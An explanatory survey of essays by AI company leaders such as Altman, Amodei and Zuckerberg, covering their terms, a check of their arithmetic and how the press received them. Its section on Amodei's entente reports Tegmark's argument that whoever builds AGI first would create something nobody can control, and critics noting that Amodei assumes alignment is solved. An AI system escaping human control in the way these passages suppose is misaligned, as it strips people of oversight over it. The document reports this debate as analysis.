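# How AI company leaders' essays about the future are written, spread and checked

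## The essays, their authors and what "reach" means

Since 2024 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies have published essays about the world they expect AI to bring. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "Machines of Loving Grace" within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published his own essay in summer 2025. In August 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) treated such essays as a familiar genre, "more philosophical than technical", in which executives define their company's place in the field.

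A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A leader's essay is a text about the long-term future of AI that the head or a senior leader of a frontier lab publishes under their own name for the general public.

### The authors and their companies

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he and his sister Daniela left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, a review on a legal-technology site. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics, which helps explain why so much of his writing is about disease.

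Amodei has written more than any of the others. After his hopeful 2024 essay, he turned to dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), to legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), and to slowing the technology down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the sequel came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

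Zuckerberg founded and controls Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that developers could download and modify. According to Griffin and Wagner, it later set up a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs and prioritized models it could keep to itself and charge for, though Zuckerberg now promises to release some open models again.

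Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is the only author in the group who does not run a company. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, compared fourteen voices, with Hassabis represented by his remarks and a call for a watchdog. Parekh also concluded that China does not produce the same kind of essay.

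### What the words mean

The authors share a small vocabulary, but they do not all mean the same things by it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In "Three Observations", Altman (2025) calls the term weakly defined and uses it more loosely to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Because his definition requires human-level ability in many fields rather than in most intellectual work, a company could announce AGI in his sense well before anyone had built it in the stricter one.

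Amodei dislikes the term and writes instead, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, of "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone and can run as millions of copies. His shorthand for this is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he was still using in his policy essay of June 2026. The definition includes the number of copies and their freedom to act because much of what Amodei expects depends on them. A single brilliant program that answered questions one at a time would not qualify.

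Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Altman shifted towards this term in early 2025. In his post "Reflections" he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, which one news story reported under the headline *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*. By June he was saying that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles, credited to Altman, mentions AGI only in passing, as TechRadar noted.

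Zuckerberg uses the same word for something more domestic. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he describes "personal superintelligence", an agent for every person that looks after their health, career and finances. His own agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends. He also imagines a superintelligent lawyer for every litigant, and he denies that a single benevolent superintelligence could exist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) lists a "personal AGI" for everyone among OpenAI's aims. The two promises seem very similar, although superintelligence is usually defined as far more capable than AGI.

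The singularity is the point at which AI improves itself so fast that the future becomes hard to predict. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build a better AI, which then helps to build an even better one. Amodei uses "the Singularity" to mean the idea that the world would change within seconds or days, and he rejects it because experiments and hardware take time however clever the researcher is. Altman keeps the word and uses it in a title, but like Amodei he describes change over years, writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit".

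Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters use the term more than company leaders do. It defines AI by its effects rather than its abilities, so a system could be transformative and still fall short of AGI.

### The texts

Twelve texts form the core of the genre up to early December 2026.

| Date | Author | Title | Length | Where | Content |
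|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | Altman | "The Intelligence Age" | about 1,000 words | own website | AI will bring broad prosperity, and superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" off |
| October 2024 | Amodei | "Machines of Loving Grace" | about 14,000 words | own website | Powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 |
| January 2025 | Altman | "Reflections" | – | own blog | OpenAI knows how to build AGI and now aims at superintelligence |
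| 9 February 2025 | Altman | "Three Observations" | about 1,100 words | own blog | AI's cost falls tenfold a year while its value climbs steeply |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman | "The Gentle Singularity" | about 1,600 words | own blog | The takeoff has started and will feel manageable |
| 30 July 2025 | Zuckerberg | "Personal Superintelligence" | about 600 words | Meta's website | Superintelligence should serve individuals, not replace them |
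| 26 January 2026 | Amodei | "The Adolescence of Technology" | about 20,000 words | own website | Powerful AI brings grave dangers, and people can overcome them |
| June 2026 | Amodei | "Policy on the AI Exponential" | – | own website | Lawmaking moves too slowly for AI |
| 10 August 2026 | Zuckerberg | "The Future is for Everyone" | 6,542 words | Meta's newsroom | Spreading superintelligence widely keeps power in balance |
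| 6 September 2026 | Pachocki | "An Alien Mind" | just under 3,000 words | OpenAI's website | No lab has solved safety well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | about 3,800 words | own website | Labs should slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" | – | own website | Principles for legislation, with steps Anthropic has already taken |

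Published accounts disagree about some of these details. Barkett (2026), *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of the two 2024 essays, opens by dating Altman's to October and Amodei's to a month later, though its data section gives both dates correctly. Grosser (2024), *The Intelligence Age Altman Redacted by Grosser*, confirms the date of Altman's essay. The artist Ben Grosser printed out Altman's page on 26 September 2024 to black out most of its words, and "September 23, 2024" is still visible in the finished work.

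The lengths are less precise. Barkett puts "Machines of Loving Grace" at about 10,000 words and EDRM at 14,000, or 28 pages. The larger figure fits the complete text better. The 20,000-word figure for "The Adolescence of Technology" comes from Fortune (2026), while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whose writers had the essay before publication, gives 38 pages. The exact count for Zuckerberg's essay comes from PPC Land, an advertising trade site. The count for "We Must Pace the Frontier" comes from a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

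### A kind of writing of its own

Barkett treats the chief executive's essay to the public as a genre with its own conventions, distinct from shareholder letters, congressional testimony and technical blog posts. The differences are easiest to see when these essays are compared with other texts by the same companies and their observers.

A careful forecaster names an event, a date and a probability, and says in advance what would count as a miss. The leaders write sentences that look similar. In "The Gentle Singularity" Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", but he gave no test for what counts as a novel insight. Amodei says that his list of medical advances rests on no rigorous method and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong. He included them because he thinks a concrete vision helps discussion more than a heavily hedged one.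 Grading such an essay line by line as a forecast asks for more than its author offered, but readers can still hold the leaders to the dates they published.

Altman's blog also carries product announcements. On 30 September 2025 he used it to launch Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. Within the week, in *Sora update #1* (2025), he promised rights holders more control over the use of their characters and said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with them. A film studio could find out fairly soon whether OpenAI had followed through. "The Gentle Singularity", on the same blog, doesn't announce a product, and much of it concerns the 2030s.

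A company policy paper sets out an institution's position and proposes particular measures to officials. OpenAI's 13-page "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", from April 2026, proposes wider unemployment benefits and health coverage for workers whom AI permanently replaces, with a way to scale them back once things settle, according to BestHub's *Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is Near*. A legislator can accept one such measure and reject another. A leader's essay is more personal. Pachocki's "An Alien Mind" begins with a night at the office in 2023, when he and a colleague tried to take in that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. OpenAI also published an unsigned company post at the same time, and that post was full of figures. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours still needed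 a human to step in at least once.

Meta used one slogan in several forms in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes a video advertisement released in July with the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers". Five days after that report, The Wall Street Journal published Zuckerberg's opinion piece *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). The long essay followed on 10 August. It gave Zuckerberg room to argue that the future is for everyone, which an advertisement only has to assert, and he used thought experiments, objections and policy proposals to do so.

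The essays of 2026, however, carry much more company business than those of 2024. Griffin and Wagner reported that on the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta also announced a new downloadable model and a $1 billion fund for communities around its data centers. In Part 2 of "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz led with that disclosure, which would have been news in any format.

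Barkett believes a leader's essay carries weight because of the position of the person who signs it, and that the same claims from an anonymous blogger would carry none. This is plausible, but a close reading of the texts cannot establish it, and Barkett concedes that the method does not show how audiences respond.

### Four meanings of reach

Reach can mean how many people read a text, how much press coverage it gets, how widely others adopt its wording, or how many people believe it, and each of these needs its own measure.

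Readers are the people who open the text itself. Nearly 600,000 people read "The Gentle Singularity", according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). Figures like this usually come from page counters, which count visits whether or not the visitor finishes the text.

Press coverage is the number and prominence of news stories about a text. Many people know an essay only through these stories, and often they see just one sentence of it. The headline of Morris (2024), published the day after "The Intelligence Age" appeared, quoted four of the essay's roughly one thousand words: *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*.

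Adoption means that other people use an author's words, with or without naming the author. Researchers can trace it by searching news archives or legislative records for a phrase such as "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A match shows that the phrase is in use, but not that the person using it agrees with the author, since critics borrow phrases too.

Belief, meaning whether the essay changed what people think about AI, is the hardest to measure. It requires a survey or, better, an experiment that compares people who read the essay with people who did not. It also matters whose belief is measured. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) records that both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to "We Must Pace the Frontier". The approval of two rival executives is informative about the industry but not about the public.

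A text can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Within a day of "The Future is for Everyone", Bloomberg had summarized its main points and the Associated Press had sent out a story by Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. The technology site 404 Media also covered it, under the headline *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*. That article counts as much as a friendly one in a tally of press coverage, although its writer plainly believed very little of what Zuckerberg had said.

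## Dario Amodei's 2024 essay on AI-driven abundance and its reception

"Machines of Loving Grace" appeared on 11 October 2024. Its title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem about people living at ease among benevolent computers. Until then Amodei had talked mostly about AI's dangers, and he opens by explaining why. He thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits whatever he said, while the risks depended on what people did. He also worried that an AI company praising AI sounds like a propagandist, and that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the subject look unserious. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need hope as well as fear. All his forecasts assume that "everything goes right" with AI.

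### Why more intelligence is not enough

Amodei examines what could happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He does not try to prove that it is coming, and he thinks it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He defines powerful AI as a system that can use a computer as a remote employee would, spend days or weeks on a task, order materials, and direct experiments through robots or by instructing people. Each of its millions of copies works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

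Amodei rejects both the idea of an overnight Singularity and the opposite view, that an AI workforce would add very little because society and the physical world limit the pace of change. He does credit the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising that second concern seriously.

To find a position in between, he borrows a term from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output that a little more of it brings. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way and asking what runs short once there is plenty of it. He names five limits:

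- Cells, animals and machinery work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic. Small errors grow so quickly that a huge increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
- People set limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. He thinks some of these are mistaken, and gives nuclear power as an example.
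- Physical laws do not bend at all.

Most of these limits loosen with time. A brilliant biologist cannot make a mouse age faster, but might invent a test on cells in a dish that makes the mouse unnecessary. Amodei therefore expects intelligence to run into bottlenecks at first and to get around more of them later. In a footnote he applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen but have a smaller effect than people imagine, because something other than intelligence will be in short supply. His forecasts depend on this assumption, because if AI sped up its own development much more than he assumes, the fairly stable world in which he sets them would not last five years.

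The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a different kind of limit, which the economist Noah Smith discusses in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet suspects that intelligence has an optimum, so that increasing it is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. In the version of the post that Asia Times reprinted, Smith contrasts this with the view of a writer named Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions for AI's slow economic impact. Teslo's explanation is close to Amodei's own list of limits. Chollet's would weaken the essay's argument less than it might seem, since Amodei relies on AI's speed and on millions of copies as well as on its intelligence.

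### The tenfold claim

Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. Examples include CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because they depend mainly on talent. The same few people tend to make them, often in small projects that nobody thought promising. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue many at once.

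Amodei concludes that hundreds of breakthroughs are already possible but unnoticed. The story of CRISPR is suggestive, but it is only one example, and late discoveries are easy to find in hindsight.

Amodei's main forecast is that biology and medicine will advance ten times faster, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very skeptical that a century's progress could happen in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average. The difference is that the longer period leaves time for slow experiments to finish.

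### How a slow trial shrinks the speed-up

A tenfold gain in discovery does not bring each new drug ten times sooner. Let D be the years that discovery takes, F the years of testing that AI cannot shorten, and k the factor by which AI speeds up discovery. Then:

new total time = D/k + F

overall speed-up = (D + F) / (D/k + F)

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug needs five years of discovery and five years of clinical trials. If discovery becomes 10 times faster (k = 10), it takes half a year and the trials still take five, so the total falls from 10 years to 5.5. The whole process becomes about 1.8 times faster, and even instant discovery would make it only twice as fast.

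Amodei replies that trials need not take so long. He says most are slow because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in 9 months, and he thinks 2 months would arguably have been enough. He allows about a year for trials of a drug that works really well. The drug in the example would then take 1.5 years instead of 10, about 6.7 times as fast. He also expects success to take "a few tries". Three tries in a row would take 4.5 years with one-year trials and 16.5 years with five-year trials.

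A whole field can advance faster than a single drug can, because it can test many drugs at once. Suppose a field now produces one new treatment a year, and AI raises the number of drugs entering trials that will eventually succeed to ten a year. If trials take five years, the field will keep producing one treatment a year for the first five years, and ten a year after that.

| Length of new trials | Time for one drug | Treatments after 5 years | Treatments after 10 years |
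|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 5-year trials | 10 years | 5 | 10 |
| AI, 5-year trials | 5.5 years | 5 | 55 |
| AI, 1-year trials | 1.5 years | 45 | 95 |

The field used to produce one treatment a year, so 55 treatments amount to 55 years of ordinary progress. Amodei's range therefore holds over ten years even if trials stay slow, but not over five, because patients would have gained nothing by then. Both timelines also require finding the patients, clinics and money for ten times as many trials, a problem he does not discuss.

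### From cancer to the economy

The medical forecasts include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, preventing Alzheimer's, and cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. Amodei points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. AI would therefore have to do more than compress a century of progress at the old rate into a shorter period.

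He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150, and calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. The comparison is weak, as he partly admits, because most of the earlier gain came from fewer children dying, which did not require slowing aging.

Amodei expects the same compression in neuroscience, with cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He is less sure about conditions caused by brain structure. He thinks mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into software, will probably take longer than 5 to 10 years.

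Amodei says he is less confident about poverty, because economies involve more human constraints than laboratories do. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person for the region, 20% annual growth would give roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure in 2024 was around $13,000, so the region would get close to that level in ten years but not in five. Population growth would make it harder to reach.

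His confidence falls again when he turns to governance. AI helps with propaganda and surveillance, and Amodei sees no strong reason to think it will favor democracy or peace by itself. He therefore proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He thinks that if democracies held that lead, AI might come to favor democracy everywhere, partly by giving dissidents tools that censors couldn't block. He also imagines AI helping courts to judge more consistently and citizens to get the public services they are entitled to. He warns that these ideas are vague and may be unrealistic.

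Amodei says the section on work is short because clear answers are lacking. He isn't very worried about meaning, since people already enjoy games and sports at which others are far better. Income worries him more. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10% and earn more for it. After that, comparative advantage may protect them for a while, because even a worker who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. In the long run he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this protection fails and the current economic setup no longer makes sense. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. He also raises the possibility of an economy run by AI systems, which would hand out resources to people. He gives no dates or figures for any of this.

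### First reports and enthusiastic readers

The first responses came within a day. In *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blogger who had not yet finished the essay had already found it mind-blowing several times. The following Monday, Cheung's *Anthropic CEO predicts AI utopia* (2024) summarized the essay for newsletter subscribers as predicting a century of scientific progress in a decade, and asked how accurate that was.

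The general technology press was less friendly. In The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024), Kylie Robison read the essay as a pitch to investors, and Quartz also tied it to Anthropic's efforts to raise money. Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* teased Amodei for warning against grandiosity and then being grandiose himself.

Robison also mistakenly listed mind uploading as part of the future Amodei envisions. Amodei had mentioned uploaded minds in his introduction as an example of the science-fiction baggage he wanted to avoid. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic CEO Channels His Inner Altman to Envision AI’s Promise* (2024) repeated the mistake and credited The Verge. Windows Central's *Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner* put mind uploading in its headline and attributed to Amodei an estimate of trillions of dollars for data centers that does not appear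 in the essay.

Favorable coverage also contained errors. Fast Company's *Smart look at our AI Future by Anthropic CEO, Dario Amodei* (2024) explained the limits Amodei sees on the speed of progress better than most coverage did, but said that breakthroughs like CRISPR could come every 10 years instead of every 100. Amodei thinks they already come about once a year and could come ten times as often, so the article understated the rate he forecast by a factor of 100.

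Readers who worked with AI tended to like the essay for being specific. Krohn (2024), in *The Anthropic CEO's Techno-Utopia*, thought the definition of powerful AI had attracted the most attention. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, found the essay more exciting than the work of habitual optimists because Amodei usually wrote about risk. The lawyer Ralph Losey, in his review for EDRM, praised its "rigorous analysis", which was generous given Amodei's own disclaimer about his method.

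### Too fast or too slow?

Cowen, whose doubts Amodei had mentioned in the essay, replied in two sentences on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he agreed with much of the essay but thought that human imperfections, institutions and laws would slow progress more than Amodei allowed. They accept the same list of limits but disagree about how much those limits will slow progress. The essay can't settle this disagreement because Amodei gives no number for any of the limits except the length of a trial.

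The biology writer McCarty devoted a whole article, *Levers for Biological Progress*, to the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #86* (2024), an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, has the broadest collection of early reactions. In it, the essayist T. Greer doubts that countries could turn new technology into economic gains within 5 to 10 years, an objection mainly to the essay's section on poverty. Greer also points out that liberal parties lose free elections in much of the world, so spreading uncensored information might not spread liberal democracy.

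Mowshowitz thought Amodei was too cautious. He argued that a rich society that badly wanted these cures would run experiments in parallel and find ways around many of the rules. He also thought it very unlikely that AI would reach the level Amodei defined and then stay near it for five years or more while the economy carried on as normal.

Amodei expected some readers to find his vision tame. In a footnote he told them to "touch grass" (get out more), and added that a tame future is good because people can absorb only so much change at once. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected that this is a reason to want slow change, not evidence that change will be slow. Another reader replied that Amodei was describing a good future rather than predicting one. Barnett's objection is stronger, since Amodei calls his claims predictions and says he means them "earnestly and sincerely".

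### The entente and the problem of control

Mowshowitz liked the essay overall but complained that Amodei "assumes a can opener", a reference to the joke about an economist stranded with canned food. He meant that Amodei assumes alignment, the task of making an AI system act as people intend, will be solved. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would respect human limits, and that an unaligned one takes the discussion back to risks, which he had set aside. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared this to admiring what people could do with nuclear explosions if they could shape them at will, when shaping an explosion is harder than making one.

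Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defended the essay in the same round of reactions collected by Mowshowitz. Critch thought that the people building AI were the essay's most important audience and needed a shared idea of what they were working toward. He agreed that it was not ideal reading for lawmakers. His defense is fair for the chapters on disease but weaker for the entente, which is a proposal to governments. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, asked how rival states would react to a public plan for their permanent inferiority, and thought threats, cyberattacks and blockades more likely than surrender.

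The longest attack on the entente came that October from Max Tegmark, who leads a research group on AI safety at MIT. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) starts from the phrase "scaling quickly", which he takes to mean racing to build AGI. He argues that China would then race too, and both sides would cut corners on safety. An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because whoever finishes first would build something that nobody can control, and everybody would lose. Amodei had hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead, but Tegmark thought an "eternal 1984" more likely, with a machine as Big Brother.

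His conclusion depends on the premise that companies will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He bases this on his group's work since 2017 and challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. The lack of a plan is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that no one will find one in time. People who fear permanent dictatorship more than losing control of AI may prefer the entente even if it carries some risk.

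Tegmark proposes "tool AI" as an alternative, meaning controllable AI that helps people with particular goals. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards. AGI makers would have to wait until they could offer numerical guarantees, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already must. He believes such tools can deliver almost everything people hope for from AI, and mentions the Nobel Prize that had just been awarded for one.

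Amodei dedicates his essay to the winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which honored AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He treats AlphaFold as a narrow preview of AI that plans and runs research by itself. If a tenfold speed-up in biology needs that kind of AI, Tegmark's plan would postpone many of the cures. Tegmark thinks a delay of a couple of decades is acceptable. Amodei later moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position. By September 2026 he was asking labs to slow their capability gains, which is hard to reconcile with scaling quickly.

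### The essay in 2026, and what reporters left out

By 2026 journalists treated the essay as a landmark. In January Axios introduced "The Adolescence of Technology" as a sequel to Amodei's "famous" earlier essay. John Herrman, in *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), described the 2024 essay as widely read and cautiously optimistic. A University of Virginia author who follows AI in biology argued in *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026) that the two essays complement each other and that the later one forces readers to be more honest about the dangers.

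Few readers of the first news reports would have called the essay cautious. The reports passed on Amodei's general disclaimers but mostly dropped the conditions attached to particular claims. The Verge quoted his remark that the whole essay consists of guesses, Quartz quoted his doubt that such a world is realistic, and Sherwood News noted "plenty of hedging". But The Verge also called it premature to say that AI might "structurally favor democracy", without mentioning that Amodei expects this only if democracies already control the most powerful AI. None of the three reports explained his five limits, which separate his forecast from a simple promise of miracles.

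The section on work received the least press coverage. Sherwood News listed work among the essay's topics but reported nothing from the section, and The Verge, Quartz, Windows Central and Fast Company left it out entirely. Their readers learned about cures for disease, but not that Amodei expected the current economic setup to stop making sense. Bloggers paid the section more attention. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* highlighted the passage on meaning on the first day, and Mowshowitz quoted it at length to disagree with it. He guessed that comparative advantage would stop protecting workers fairly quickly, and that a life of games and hobbies would feel empty unless people also found some larger purpose behind it.

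## Sam Altman's posts on superintelligence and how the press covered them

Altman published a much shorter essay on his own website eighteen days before Amodei's came out. He expects many of the same benefits as Amodei but writes far less about what could delay them. He published three more posts over the next nine months. In the first post, he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and in the last he wrote that the takeoff had already started.

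### "The Intelligence Age" and "Reflections"

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) credits the prosperity he expects to one discovery, that deep learning works. Deep learning means training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Companies found that these networks improved predictably as they spent more on them, and Altman expects further spending to bring further improvement. He grants that many details remain open but is sure that "we will solve the remaining problems". He predicts that everyone will eventually have a team of virtual experts, that children will have tutors for any subject, and that humanity will fix the climate and discover all of physics.

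Altman says his forecast depends on society building enough chips and power plants. With too few, he warns, AI will be so scarce that countries fight wars over it and mostly rich people get to use it. That may be true, but it also makes the spending OpenAI needed sound like a public duty.

Altman's *Reflections*, from January 2025, is mostly a memoir. It recounts ChatGPT's growth to more than 300 million weekly users and his firing by OpenAI's board over a video call in November 2023. He calls that episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. The forecasts take up a few sentences near the end. He is confident that OpenAI knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and he thinks the first AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, may "join the workforce" in 2025.

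It is unclear which definition "traditionally" refers to. TIME explained the sentence with an older OpenAI definition, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat (2025) used another of the company's definitions, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". An economist could try to test the definition in TIME by checking which paid jobs AI can do, but there is no obvious way to test the one in VentureBeat.

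Two weeks later, Altman told fans on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and asked them to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI employees had been posting hints about new models and that some fans had concluded the company had already reached AGI.

### The arithmetic of "Three Observations"

In February 2025 Altman published *Three Observations*, which sets out the economic case for spending so much on AI. The post consists largely of three claims and what he thinks follows from them.

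He begins with resources. A model's intelligence, he writes, roughly equals the logarithm of the computing power and data that go into training and running it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

Suppose that ten times the resources raise intelligence by one step. Progress can then continue, but the next step takes a hundred times the original resources, and the one after that a thousand. Altman relies here on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fitted to the performance of earlier models. These formulas predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, and Altman adds the assumption that this measures intelligence.

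His next claim is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compares this with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. Over three years the two work out as follows:

Altman's rule: 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times cheaper

Moore's law: 2 × 2 = 4 times cheaper

A task that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 after three years under Altman's rule and $250 under Moore's law. The second price is 250 times the first, so he has some reason to call his trend "unbelievably stronger". But Moore's law changed the world by continuing for decades, and Altman based his rule on about two years of prices.

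The software developer Simon Willison quoted this passage on his blog, including the example Altman gives as evidence. Altman writes that the price per token (a token is a piece of a word) dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over 18 months that would be about 28-fold a year, much faster than his own rule. But at launch, OpenAI charged developers $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 and $5 for GPT-4o, a sixfold drop. Altman probably had GPT-4o mini in mind, a smaller model that came out two months after GPT-4o and was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output. All of these figures are also prices rather than costs, and a company can cut its prices by accepting a lower profit.

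The last claim is that the value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence rises in equal steps. This means each step multiplies value by a larger number than the step before, whereas in ordinary exponential growth the multiplier stays the same. The invented numbers below illustrate why Altman needs the stronger claim.

| Steps up in intelligence | Spending | Value if every step multiplies it by 5 | Value if the multiplier doubles each time (5, 10, 20, 40) |
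|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 625 | 40,000 |

Investors fall further behind with every step if the multiplier stays at 5, but if it rises, they lose at first, break even at the third step and are far ahead by the fourth. Altman sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. That conclusion depends mostly on his claim about value, the only one of the three for which he gives no data.

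The rest of the post is more cautious than its economics. Altman imagines a software agent that can do most tasks of up to a couple of days that an engineer with a few years' experience could do. It would need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things, but a company could run a million of them. He expects land and luxury goods to become more expensive while most other things get cheaper. He also worries that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up", and raises the idea of giving everyone on Earth a budget of computing power.

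In a footnote, Altman says the post's use of "AGI" doesn't change OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its largest backer. He calls the footnote silly, but the Washington Times (2025) cited reports that the two companies had tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, and that OpenAI could keep more of its earnings after reaching it.

In *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler had trouble working out what the post was for. He noted that it appeared on a personal blog but read like an official company statement. The post also came out just before the Super Bowl, during which OpenAI ran its first television commercial, which Siegler thought was almost the opposite of the post.

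### "The Gentle Singularity"

*The Gentle Singularity*, Altman's June 2025 essay, gives a fuller account of why progress should speed up, describing several loops that feed one another. Researchers use AI to do AI research faster. Income from AI pays for data centers, which run better AI. Once people have built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, and eventually more chips and data centers. As this work becomes automatic, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses.

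Altman calls the present stage a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because AI doesn't yet rewrite its own code without help. His evidence is that scientists report being two or three times more productive with AI. Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* reprints an exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages hadn't doubled or tripled too. Wages adjust slowly and depend on more than output, so Hanson's question doesn't refute the claim. But people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence for a claim this important.

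Altman has no equivalent of Amodei's five limits. He doesn't discuss what would run short once robots can build more robots, though even a mine run by robots would need someone to approve it first.

Altman justifies the word "gentle" with a point about exponential curves, which look vertical ahead and flat behind from anywhere on them. He infers that living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable", as the five years since 2020 did. His description of the curve is right, but the inference doesn't follow. The amount of change grows each year on an exponential curve, and nothing about its shape guarantees that people can keep up.

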